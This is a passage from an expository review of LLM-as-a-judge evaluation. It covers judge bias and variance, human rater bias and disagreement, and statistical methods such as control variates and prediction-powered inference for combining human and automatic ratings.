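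Choosing between the two judges at random would turn only a small part of their leniency into variance. They score 16.3 points too high on average, and each differs from that average by 6.75 points. Their mean squared leniency of 311 would split into a squared bias of 265 and a variance of 46. The judges' scores also correlated more closely with each other, at 0.53, than with human scores, so the judges probably shared other errors. A pool of judges that make the same mistakes has much the same bias as a single judge.

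### Adding variance on purpose

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built simulated annotators for *AlpacaFarm* so that researchers could study how chatbots learn from human preferences without paying for human labels. They wanted these annotators to be inconsistent. In most of the methods they tested, annotators compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Researchers then adjust the chatbot, or select among its answers, to get high predicted rewards. Up to a point, people like the results better. Beyond that point, the predicted reward keeps rising but people like the results less, because the process exploits the reward model's mistakes, a problem called over-optimisation.

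A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as another person did, but it was too consistent to reproduce this effect. Dubois and colleagues therefore combined 13 simulated annotators, built from GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older Davinci003 with various prompts. For training, they also flipped 25% of the labels at random. They measured variance as the leave-one-out error.

| Source of the labels | Variance | Over-optimisation |
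|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
| 13 annotators, no flips | 0.26 | No |
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | Yes |

The random label flips, which correspond to occasion noise in people, contributed more to over-optimisation than the differences between annotators did. Over-optimisation also seemed to appear with the single GPT-4 prompt once the researchers flipped some of its labels, but it did not appear with the 13 annotators when no labels were flipped.

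The result is weaker evidence about people than the table suggests. Dubois and colleagues tried flipping 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation, so they tuned the simulation to show the effect. The random flips were also equally likely on easy and difficult pairs, whereas people disagree mostly on difficult ones. The experiment still shows that random label errors can be enough to cause over-optimisation.

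Flipping a quarter of all labels does not change the typical verdict. If 80% of labels for a pair favour answer A, the flips reduce this to 65%, which is still a majority. With unlimited labels, a reward model could still learn the same preferences. But the researchers had labels for only about 10,000 instructions, and a reward model trained on so few will learn some of the chance errors as if they were real preferences.

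Training on the consistent judge's labels also produced a better chatbot. Human raters compared each chatbot's answers with those of Davinci003. The starting model won 44% of the comparisons. It won 43% after training on the inconsistent simulated labels, 50% after training on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, and 55% after training on human labels. With 805 test instructions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gap between 43% and 50% is unlikely to be chance. Consistency may not be the only reason for the gap, because most of the 13 simulated annotators that produced the inconsistent labels used weaker models than GPT-4.

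Random inconsistency doesn't help in evaluation, where each verdict should be as close as possible to the true label. Flipping a quarter of the verdicts would halve every difference in win rate, so detecting the same difference would take about four times as many comparisons. Dubois and colleagues therefore used the 13 annotators without flips to evaluate the finished chatbots.

When the aim is to simulate human annotators, individual labels need to vary as human labels do, including the mistakes, because those mistakes affect what the reward model learns. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, further optimisation appeared to do no harm. Generating 1,024 answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward also looked much better than reinforcement learning, whereas with human labels reinforcement learning did better. Training on the inconsistent annotators' labels produced a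 worse chatbot, but it predicted the results of training on human labels more accurately.

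## What if the human raters are biased, or disagree for good reasons?

If human raters share a bias, collecting more ratings from the same kind of people will not reveal it. The decomposition gives people a bias of zero because it defines the true label as whatever most of them would say. A judge therefore looks less biased if it repeats the raters' shared mistakes than if it avoids them. The definition also counts every minority answer as noise, including those given for good reasons.

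### Why a shared bias cancels out

To describe human bias, we need a standard outside the ratings. Let z be the score an output deserves by such a standard, for example a careful count of its factual errors. Suppose people overrate the output by h points on average and a judge overrates it by b points. The true score y*, which is the average human rating, is then z + h, and the judge's main prediction m is z + b. The squared bias we measure is

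(y* − m)² = (h − b)²

The deserved score cancels, leaving only the difference between the two errors. Noise depends on how far the ratings scatter around their average, and variance on how far the judge's scores scatter around theirs, so neither is affected by h or b. If people and the judge both became 10 points more generous, none of the three estimates would change.

Suppose a padded answer deserves 60 points and people give it 66 on average. A judge that also averages 66 has a measured bias of 0. A judge that averages 60, the correct score, has a measured bias of 36, the same as one that averages 72.

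For verdicts with two possible answers, let h be the share of items on which the human majority is wrong, b the share on which the judge's main prediction is wrong, and s the share on which both are wrong. When both are wrong they agree, so

measured bias = h + b − 2s

The table shows four judges on a test set where the human majority is wrong on 20% of items.

| Judge | Real bias | Errors shared with people | Measured bias |
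|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Wrong on 10% of items, none shared | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Wrong on 15% of items, all shared | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| Makes exactly the same mistakes as people | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Knowing how often people are wrong is not enough to correct the measured bias. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that known human error rates allow a correction if human and judge errors are independent among items with the same correct answer. In the simplest case, the real bias is (measured bias − h)/(1 − 2h), which is the compression formula with the human error rate h in place of the noise. Suppose people and a judge are each wrong on 20% of items. If their errors are independent, the measured bias is 32% and the formula returns the true 20%. But if half of the judge's errors fall on items that people also get wrong, the measured bias is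 20% and the formula returns zero, even though the judge is still wrong on 20% of items.

The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* treats the human labels used to estimate the judge's error rates as true, so it does not remove shared mistakes.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models a label as the item's true value plus level noise, occasion noise and an error that comes from the item itself. An ambiguous item can lead every annotator to the same mistake. Since the true value and the item's error are both the same for everyone, repeated ratings of the item give us only the sum of the two. To separate them, we need either different raters or items whose correct answers we already know.

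### Crowdworkers and professional translators

When Mathur and colleagues asked linguists to re-rate OPPO's and Tohoku's German-to-English translations, both the raters and the question changed. Their second re-rating, of English-to-German translations, is a cleaner test because the template stayed the same and both groups of raters compared each translation with the English original. It also included a human translation.

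| | OPPO | Tohoku | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First raters (researchers and crowdworkers) | 87.4 | 88.6 | 85.1 |
| Professional linguists | 73.7 | 74.7 | 84.1 |
| Average metric score, ordinary reference | 10.05 | 10.09 | 9.14 |
| Average metric score, paraphrased reference | 11.93 | 12.07 | 15.74 |

The human translation went from 3.5 points behind Tohoku to 9.4 points ahead. The first raters gave roughly 670 ratings per system. With that many ratings, the standard error of a difference would be about 1.6 points, so chance is a poor explanation for a 13-point swing.

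With an ordinary reference, the metrics ranked the human translation last, as the first raters had. Anyone checking the metrics against those raters would have counted this as a success. The metrics matched the linguists' judgment of the human translation only when they used a reference that other linguists had reworded as heavily as possible.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared rater groups on a much larger scale. For each of two language pairs, six professional translators marked the errors in ten sets of translations from the same competition, some by machines and some by people. Separate groups of crowdworkers and professionals also scored the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6, which isolates the effect of the raters. One of the English-to-German human translations was a deliberate paraphrase. Crowdworkers rated it slightly below the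 machine system Tohoku (5.04 against 5.11), while professionals rated it higher than Tohoku (4.32 against 3.95). Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate.

They also found that most metrics agreed with the professionals' error counts better than the original WMT raters did. We can convert their published scores to pairwise accuracy, leaving out the human translations. From English to German, the WMT raters put 14 of 21 pairs of systems in the same order as the professionals (67%), while the average metric's rank correlation of 0.64 corresponds to 82%. From Chinese to English, the WMT raters matched the professionals on 18 of 28 pairs (64%), compared with 72% for the average metric. The samples are small, and many of the systems were so close that noise in the WMT ratings could explain much of the raters' shortfall.

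The result reverses when the comparison includes human translations. The metrics' average rank correlation with the professionals then falls to 0.12 for English to German and 0.16 for Chinese to English, while their correlation with the WMT raters is 0.39 and 0.43. None of these averages is statistically significant, but we would expect this pattern if the metrics and the WMT raters both underrate human translations.

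Wei and Jia assume that crowdworkers are unbiased, and they point out that Freitag and colleagues in effect assume this of professionals instead. The choice affects the break-even point. Suppose we take the professionals as the standard, and the crowd's average differs from theirs by a typical offset of τc, however many ratings we collect. In the earlier model, the break-even point becomes

n* = 2σ² / (τ² − τc²)

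where τ is now the metric's typical offset from the professionals. If τ is still 1.7 points and τc is 1 point, BERTScore's break-even point rises from 600 judgments to about 900. If τc is at least as large as τ, no number of crowd ratings can match the metric.

Professionals are probably the better standard for translation, because they can read the original and have to show what is wrong when they mark errors. But they may share a preference for the way professionals translate. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) found that professionals agree with one another more than non-experts do and see a wider gap between human and machine translations, and their common training could explain both findings.

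### Summaries and chatbot answers

When we plant errors in a text, we know the correct answers without relying on the raters. *LongEval* (2023) describes a qualification task in which people had to detect errors inserted into summaries. Crowdworkers were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time.

The crowdworkers' kappa, or agreement beyond chance, was only 0.15, but independent mistakes would have produced an even lower value. If half the items contained an error and each worker was right 62% of the time on every item, kappa would be about 0.06. The workers therefore seem to have tended to make mistakes on the same items. If difficulty follows a bell curve, a kappa of 0.15 implies that a majority vote would be wrong on about a fifth of the items, even with an unlimited number of these workers.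 The decomposition sets human bias to zero, but this rough estimate from one screening task shows how large it could be.

The summaries that Wei and Jia analysed provide another test, because crowdworkers rated them as well as experts. *SummEval* (2020) averaged the scores of five crowdworkers and of three experts for each summary and found a correlation close to 0 between the two groups. (This concerns individual summaries, so the groups may have agreed more about whole systems.)

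Noise cannot explain such a low correlation. The crowdworkers' agreement coefficient was 0.49, and the experts' was 0.41 in a first round and 0.71 in a second. With agreement at these levels, the two groups' average scores would have correlated at roughly 0.75 to 0.85 if both groups had been estimating the same true scores, so they must have been estimating different things. The crowdworkers' scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance followed similar patterns, which may mean that an overall impression influenced all four.

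In the first round, the experts agreed with one another less than the crowdworkers did, so we cannot identify the better raters by their agreement. The experts then re-examined the scores they disagreed on most, while able to see one another's first-round scores, and their agreement rose. The second round probably corrected some mistakes, but it may also have moved scores towards the group's average. Either change would appear as a reduction in noise in the decomposition.

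People and automatic judges both appear to be biased toward longer chatbot answers. When one answer was clearly longer, AlpacaEval's crowdworkers preferred it 64% of the time and its GPT-4 judge 68%. When only one answer contained a list, crowdworkers preferred it 61% of the time and the judge 69%. Longer answers may really be better, so we do not know how often they should be preferred. If the correct rate were 50%, the crowdworkers' rate would be 14 points too high and the judge's 18, but comparing the two would show only a 4-point difference.

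The benchmark's developers do not fully trust their human labels, because the crowdworkers tended to favour style over factual accuracy and 16 workers cannot represent everyone. They also suspect that the preference for longer answers reflects how they collected the ratings more than what people want. They later added a statistical adjustment that estimates how the judge would have voted if both answers had been equally long. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where a different and larger group of people votes, from about 0.93 to 0.98. Removing a preference that the crowdworkers shared therefore brought the ranking closer to that of other people.

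*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists other human weaknesses, such as deferring to apparent authority and overlooking misinformation, and cites evidence that human evaluators can be more biased than the models.

### When metrics rank above the raters

As metrics improve, errors in the human standard matter more. Proietti and colleagues used one set of professional error annotations from each of several WMT competitions as the standard, and ranked both metrics and other human evaluators against it. In the 2024 English-to-Spanish data, the metric CometKiwi-XXL had a soft pairwise accuracy of 86.1%, while human evaluators using a simpler procedure had 80.1%. On individual Chinese-to-English translations from 2023, the metric XCOMET-Ensemble scored 54.6%, while two other sets of professional annotations, made with the same procedure as the standard, scored 51.7%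 and 52.9%.

Proietti and colleagues do not conclude that metrics have reached human accuracy. The measure they used for individual translations favours evaluators that give continuous scores, and people don't give scores of that kind. One test set had only 145 segments that every human evaluator had rated. A metric that judges only fluency also ranked level with the human evaluators in the 2024 data, which suggests that the translations may have been too easy to tell apart.

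A metric can also rise in the ranking by learning the habits of the raters who supply the standard. If those raters are too lenient by h points, a metric that learns their leniency will have a measured bias of 0, and other professionals who score correctly will have one of h². The metric would then rank above those professionals because it copied the raters' error. Proietti and colleagues mention a metric that its developers explicitly trained to match the raters behind the standard, and it agreed with them exceptionally closely.

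This limits what we can learn from human labels about the newest judges. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that on some translation tasks, agreement between language models and people is already indistinguishable from agreement between people, although this varies with the annotation scheme, language pair and subject. Once two judges have reached that level, a small difference in their agreement with one group of raters is weak evidence about which judge is more accurate.

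Better labels would help. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that improved procedures are not enough without annotations from skilled linguists. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found evidence that annotations improve when a professional translator reviews and revises an earlier set, whether that set came from the same person, a colleague or an automatic system. Starting from automatic annotations takes no extra human time, but it seems risky for labels used to test metrics. If reviewers tend to accept what they see, the labels will keep some of the automatic system's errors, and metrics similar to that system will look better than they are.

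### Disagreement for good reasons

So far we have assumed that each item has one correct answer, which raters may get wrong. Many researchers reject this assumption for subjective questions. They use the term "human label variation" for disagreement that reflects real differences in how people understand an item. Those who take a "perspectivist" approach keep the individual labels instead of merging them. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) gives the example of a request that one person finds polite and another finds neutral. Giving such an item a single label overstates how certain the answer is.

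The objection is strongest when raters disagree along social lines. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) notes that a phrase can be acceptable in some groups and offensive in others, and that merging the labels can build the majority's view into the benchmark. Suppose 100 people judge whether a chatbot's joke is offensive, and 16 of the 80 people in one group say yes, as do 18 of the 20 in another. That makes 34 in total, so the true label is "not offensive" and the noise is 34%. But only 18 of the 100 people disagree with the majority of their own group, so almost half of the apparent noise is a difference between the groups. A judge that always answers "not offensive" has no bias when measured against the majority label, although it contradicts nine out of ten people in the smaller group.

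We could instead define a separate true label for each group. The same judge would then be unbiased for the larger group and biased for the smaller one. Chew and colleagues go further and give each annotator their own true label. They also propose a way to check whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or many.

Treating all disagreement as legitimate would be just as wrong. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticises earlier work for overlooking that variation in labels contains both noise and signal. Asking the same people twice helps to separate the two, because people should usually repeat a considered opinion but often won't repeat a careless click. But a stable answer can still be wrong. In an example from Chew and colleagues, two annotators assess the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. The one with medical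 expertise marks it true both times and the other marks it false both times, so their disagreement is stable even though it isn't a difference in values.

### An item split 55 to 45

The true label is least informative when people are almost evenly divided. Suppose 55% of people prefer answer A and 45% prefer B, so the true label is A. A judge that always picks A has a bias of 0 and one that always picks B has a bias of 1, the largest possible difference, even though the first disagrees with 45% of people and the second with 55%.

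An alternative is to score a judge against the whole distribution of human answers. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes one such measure, soft accuracy, which is the overlap between the predicted distribution and the human one. A simple version takes the smaller of the judge's share and the human share for each answer and adds them up. If 55% of the human answers are A, a judge that always picks A has an overlap of 0.55 + 0 = 55%.

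| Judge | Error against the true label | Disagreement with one person | Overlap with human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| Always B | 100% | 55% | 45% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| A on 55% of runs | 45% | 49.5% | 100% |

The coin toss has an overlap of 95% because people are almost evenly divided. Its overlap would be only 55% on an item that people split 95 to 5, so a judge scores higher across a varied test set if it recognises which items are contested. The judge in the last row has an overlap of 100%, but its single verdicts are nearly as unreliable as a coin toss. A judge that reports "55% would prefer A" every time is more useful because it has the same overlap and no variance.

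The main reply to perspectivists is that many decisions need one answer. A moderator has to remove a comment or leave it up, and a developer can usually release only one version of a system. *Instance-Level Costs* objects that soft measures test whether a judge's distribution matches the human one, not whether its decisions are good.

However, the best single answer may depend on the distribution of ratings. Suppose 45% of readers find a comment harmful, and leaving up a harmful comment is twice as bad as removing a harmless one. The expected loss is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 if the moderator leaves the comment up and 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 if the moderator removes it. Removing it is better, even though most readers consider it harmless. This calculation requires the 45% figure, which the majority label doesn't include.

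Majority labels can also mislead when we compare systems. If people split 55 to 45 in favour of system X over system Y on each of 100 items, X wins all 100 by majority label, just as it would if they split 95 to 5. Averaging the individual votes distinguishes a 55 to 45 split from a 95 to 5 split, but it does not show whether everyone slightly prefers X or whether 55% of people firmly prefer X and 45% firmly prefer Y. We would need several votes from each person to tell which is true. If people are firmly divided, offering both systems might be better than choosing one.

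Distributional scoring needs far more labels than most test sets have. With four raters, the observed share who prefer A has a standard error of 25 percentage points on this item, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 100 raters. Language models cannot simply supply the missing labels, because *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that studies comparing their answers with human disagreement have found only partial alignment. Careless answers also become part of the target distribution. If everyone prefers A but a tenth of raters click at random, the recorded split will be 95 to 5, and a judge that correctly picks A every time will lose 5 points of overlap.

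Keeping the whole distribution of human ratings does not remove a shared bias either. If 55% of people choose A only because it is longer, a judge that assigns A a 55% preference for the same reason has a 100% overlap with the human distribution.

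## Can human and automatic ratings be combined to reduce both kinds of error?

Yes, a small set of human ratings can remove an automatic evaluator's average bias, and a large set of automatic scores can reduce the chance error in the human average. But in published tests, combining them has rarely cut the number of human ratings needed by more than half.

Averaging removes variance but not bias, and bias alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge correctly answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and we use its answers to mark two better systems. System A correctly answers the same 80 questions and 5 more, and system B the same 80 and 15 more. The judge marks a system wrong whenever the system correctly answers a question that the judge got wrong. So A scores 95 instead of 85, and B scores 85 instead of 95. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*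 that the ranking always reverses like this when every system correctly answers all the questions that the judge does.

### Control variates

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used a standard statistical technique called control variates to estimate a system's average human score:

1. Score all the system's outputs with the metric, then rescale the scores so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
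2. Have people rate a random sample of n outputs.
3. For each rated output, multiply the metric score by the distance of the human rating from the human average. The average of these products is α, the covariance between the two.
4. Subtract α times the metric score from each human rating, and average the results.

Here is an example with four rated summaries (far fewer than anyone should use).

| Summary | Human rating | Metric score | Distance from human average × metric score |
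|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Average | 7 | 0.5 | α = 1.5 |

The metric averages 0 over all the outputs but 0.5 over these four, so the summaries people rated were probably better than average. The estimate is therefore 7 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 6.25.

The method is unbiased even if the metric is biased, because the rescaled metric scores average zero over many random samples, so subtracting a multiple of them does not change the average result. Estimating α from the same ratings adds a small bias, but this bias shrinks as 1/n, faster than the standard error, which shrinks as 1/√n.

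To see how much the method helps, let σ_f² be the variance of the outputs' true scores, σ_a² the average variance among ratings of the same output, and ρ the correlation between the metric and the true scores. By the law of total variance, a plain human average has a variance of (σ_f² + σ_a²)/n. With control variates, this becomes

(σ_f²(1 − ρ²) + σ_a²) / n

So the metric reduces the error that comes from which outputs people happened to rate, but it does nothing about inconsistency among the raters. If γ stands for σ_a²/σ_f², the share of human ratings we save is

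ρ² / (1 + γ)

This is also the squared correlation between the metric and a single human rating. Chaganty and colleagues tried two ways of judging news summaries, and the table applies the formula to both. In one, people rated overall quality from 1 to 3. In the other, they edited the summary until it was acceptable, and the score was the amount of editing.

| Metric's correlation with true scores | Rating overall quality (γ = 1.00) | Editing the summary (γ = 0.36) | Raters who never disagree (γ = 0) |
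|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 18% | 26% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 47% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 74% | 100% |

Chaganty and colleagues collected about 10,000 human judgments of summarisers and question-answering systems, and found that adding automatic scores reduced the number of human judgments needed by only 7% to 13%. The metrics predicted the quality of individual outputs poorly. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 815 were correct but scored below 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which rewards word sequences shared with a reference answer.

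Editing produced more consistent scores, but it cost about $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15. By a new calculation, with a correlation of 0.4, editing would need about a third fewer ratings to reach the same precision relative to the spread in quality, so its total cost would still be higher.

Even a perfect metric would save only half of the overall-quality ratings, because we would still need people to find out how the metric's scale relates to theirs. Chaganty and colleagues simulated a perfect metric and found savings of up to 86%. That figure seems too high, because they built the metric from the average of the same two or three ratings it was meant to predict, so it also predicted part of the raters' inconsistency.

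They also proved that no unbiased method using the same ratings and metric scores has a lower worst-case variance than control variates. To see why, suppose the true scores, metric scores and rating errors all follow bell curves. Given an output's metric score g, its human rating varies around the system's average plus αg, with a variance of σ_f²(1 − ρ²) + σ_a². The best unbiased estimate from n such ratings has that variance divided by n, and control variates match it. Their variance is the same for every other distribution with the same σ_f, σ_a and α, so their worst case is no higher than the lowest variance any unbiased method can reach in the bell-curve case.

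The method works only if people rate a random sample and the metric scores many more outputs than people do. Without those extra scores, we know the metric's overall average no more precisely than the human one, and the gain disappears. A metric that favours one system does not bias the comparison, provided people rate a random sample from every system.

### Accepting some bias

The optimality proof covers only unbiased methods, and a biased estimate can be closer to the truth. In translation, BERTScore alone was about as accurate as 600 crowd judgments per system. If we have only 100 judgments and control variates reduce the number needed by 13%, the combined estimate is unbiased but only about as accurate as 115 judgments, much less accurate than BERTScore alone.

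A weighted average of the two would do better. In the earlier model of the break-even point, BERTScore's offsets had a typical size of 1.7 points, while the gap between two human averages based on 100 judgments each has a standard error of 4.1 points. If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to the number of judgments each source is worth, so BERTScore's measured gap gets six sevenths of the weight. The combination is then worth 700 judgments, with a typical error of 1.5 points. (This is a new calculation from Wei and Jia's figures.)

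The weighted average requires a good estimate of the metric's typical offset, which has to come from earlier pairs of systems with many human ratings. It fails when the metric misjudges the new pair by more than usual, for example because one of the systems was trained to score well on that metric. Control variates would remove this error, but the weighted average would keep most of it.

### Prediction-powered inference

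Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a more general method called prediction-powered inference in 2023. For averages it is essentially equivalent to control variates, as Dorner and colleagues point out. The basic estimate is

judge's average on unlabelled outputs + average of (human label − judge's label) on labelled outputs

Suppose an automatic judge accepts 72% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers from the same system, people accept 60% and the judge accepts 70%. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about 10 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 72 − 10 = 62%.

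If the judge and the people disagree on 20% of answers, this estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human labels alone. If they disagree on 30%, the standard error is 3.8, so adding the judge makes the estimate worse. A refined version called PPI++ avoids this by choosing how much to rely on the judge:

human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled outputs − judge's average on labelled outputs)

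Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With 20% disagreement, the best value here is about 0.6. The estimate becomes 61.2%, with a standard error of 2.8 points, which is about as precise as an estimate from 300 human labels alone, though it uses only 200.

With unlimited judge labels, the largest possible saving is again the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues proved that this cannot exceed one half, so no unbiased method can save more than half the human labels, under these conditions:

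- The human label and the judge's label each have two possible values.
- The judge agrees with the human label at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task.
- The people label a uniformly random sample of items.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of those answers correctly. If the judge accepts every answer, its verdicts don't help separate right answers from wrong ones, so it saves no labels despite its high agreement. At best, the judge catches all the wrong answers but also rejects an equal number of right ones. It then flags 20% of answers, half of them by mistake, and saves 44% of the labels.

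A more accurate judge can save more labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from half the labels to three quarters, though the savings often can't reach that limit. In the earlier example, the one-half limit did not apply because the judge agreed with people on 80% of answers and the system succeeded on only about 60%, but the judge still saved only a third of the labels.

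Dorner and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, judges saved more than half the labels only when the strongest models of 2024 evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 saved nearly half the labels for some models but never reached half. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of its verdict increased the saving, to slightly above half for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

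These models are now old, but the proof depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates. The same limit applies to a stronger judge when it evaluates a model as strong as itself, unless checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Dividing the items into groups and sampling each separately can also avoid the limit, though in the experiments this rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than half compared with ordinary grouped sampling.

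### Correcting for known error rates

Another approach, which Rogan and Gladen proposed for medical tests in 1978, uses two error rates instead of one average error. A judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge accepts

θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

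θ = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones, and it accepts 60% of all answers, then the true share of good answers, θ, is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. We estimate the 90% and 70% rates from a calibration set that people have labelled.

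*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends this correction because it still works when the share of good answers changes. Suppose we calibrate the judge on a set where half the answers are good, then use it on a new set where 80% are good. It accepts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the new answers, and the formula returns the correct 80%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the 10-point overestimate measured on the calibration set and give 68%.

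When the calibration set is a random sample of the answers we want to evaluate, prediction-powered inference is more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that even its basic form has a smaller variance in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest possible variance. The table applies their formulas to the same judge, assuming 200 human labels, unlimited judge labels and that half of the answers are good.

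| Method | Standard error, in points | What must match between labelled and unlabelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 | The share of good answers |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 3.1 | The judge's average error |
| PPI++ | 2.8 | The mix of answers and the judge's behaviour |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 4.6 | The judge's two error rates |

Here, correcting the judge with its sensitivity and specificity is less precise than ignoring it and using the 200 labels directly. *How to Correctly Report* finds that if half the answers are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to be worthwhile. None of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the required accuracy on Chatbot Arena comparisons, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval. The correction is therefore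 most attractive when we can reuse an old calibration set instead of collecting new labels.

### When the judge's errors differ between systems

A reused calibration set, like von Däniken and colleagues' correction, gives misleading scores if the judge's error rates differ between systems, and it can even reverse the systems' order. Suppose we calibrate the judge on system A, for which it has the sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 used above. A's true score is 50%. System B's is 55%, but the judge accepts only 80% of B's good answers because of their style. Its specificity is still 0.7, so it accepts 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 57.5% of all B's answers. Correcting this with A's error rates gives B a score of 45.8%, so B appears about 4 points worse than A when it is actually 5 points better.

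The correction divides any such mismatch by J, so the resulting error is largest when the judge is weak. If J were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same change in sensitivity would lower B's score by 18 points instead of 9.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this reversal in real data. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions in mathematics and biology. The judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. Sharing one calibration between the models in biology produced a confidently negative estimate of the difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough gap in J also made the shared correction less accurate than the judge's raw scores.

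Fiedler therefore advises estimating J separately for each model and checking that the values are close. This requires labelled answers from every model, which removes much of the benefit of sharing labels. With those labels available, PPI++ was usually the better choice in the simulations because it remained stable when J was low.

The error rates may differ because one system is better than the other. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* that when one system is much stronger, judges easily recognise the cases where it wins but tend to miss those where it loses. When they borrowed error rates from another pair of systems with a similar raw win rate, the average error in the estimated win rate fell from 16.7 points to about 11 for summaries. For one set of stories, however, it rose from 7.9 points to between 8.1 and 12.9,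 depending on the method. Human labels on about 30% of the comparisons being evaluated were usually enough to improve on the raw win rate.

Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured on a calibration set also hold for the rest of their data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper raised similar points. In the calibration set, the judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The calibration set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not test whether the rates held for such pairs.

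Small errors in specificity change the corrected share a great deal when similar pairs are rare. If the judge called 7% of pairs similar, for example, the corrected share would be 4.5% with the measured specificity of 97%, but only 1.2% with a specificity of 94%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an alternative that builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimation and allows them to vary between groups of outputs.

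### Metrics that choose between two systems

The same correction works when an evaluator can prefer either output or declare a tie. We then need a three-by-three table, called a confusion matrix, that gives the probability of each automatic verdict for each human verdict. Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, estimate this matrix from outputs that both people and the metric have compared. Their statistical model also allows for uncertainty in the matrix itself, which matters when there are few human ratings. They use it in the following protocol:

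1. Have the metric compare the outputs of every pair of systems.
2. Collect a batch of human comparisons for each pair that is still undecided.
3. Estimate the matrix for each pair, and combine the human comparisons with the corrected metric verdicts.
4. Declare a winner if the model gives at least a 97.5% probability that one system wins more often than the other.
5. Return to step 2 until every pair is decided or the budget runs out.

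Deriu and colleagues tested combining human and automatic ratings on chatbots, summarisers and translation systems. Without correction, the metrics' results matched those of the full human evaluation on only about half of the pairs of systems. Most of the errors were cases where the metric showed a significant difference and the human evaluation had found none, but in 7% to 19% of cases the metric gave a significantly higher score to the system that people had rated worse.

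Deriu and colleagues report that the protocol requires about 50% of the usual human annotations and reaches the same outcome in 95% of cases. Their detailed results are less favourable, especially for translation.

| Task | Same outcome, uncorrected metrics | Same outcome, protocol with a metric | Annotations used, protocol with a metric | Annotations used, protocol with people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
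| Chatbots | 47% | 87–93% | 49–53% | 59% |
| Summaries (relevance) | 55% | 90–93% | 39–42% | 43% |
| Translation | 52% | 65% | 33–34% | 34% |

The last column shows that the metrics contributed little to the saving. Most of it came from stopping early on pairs with a clear winner, which requires no metric.

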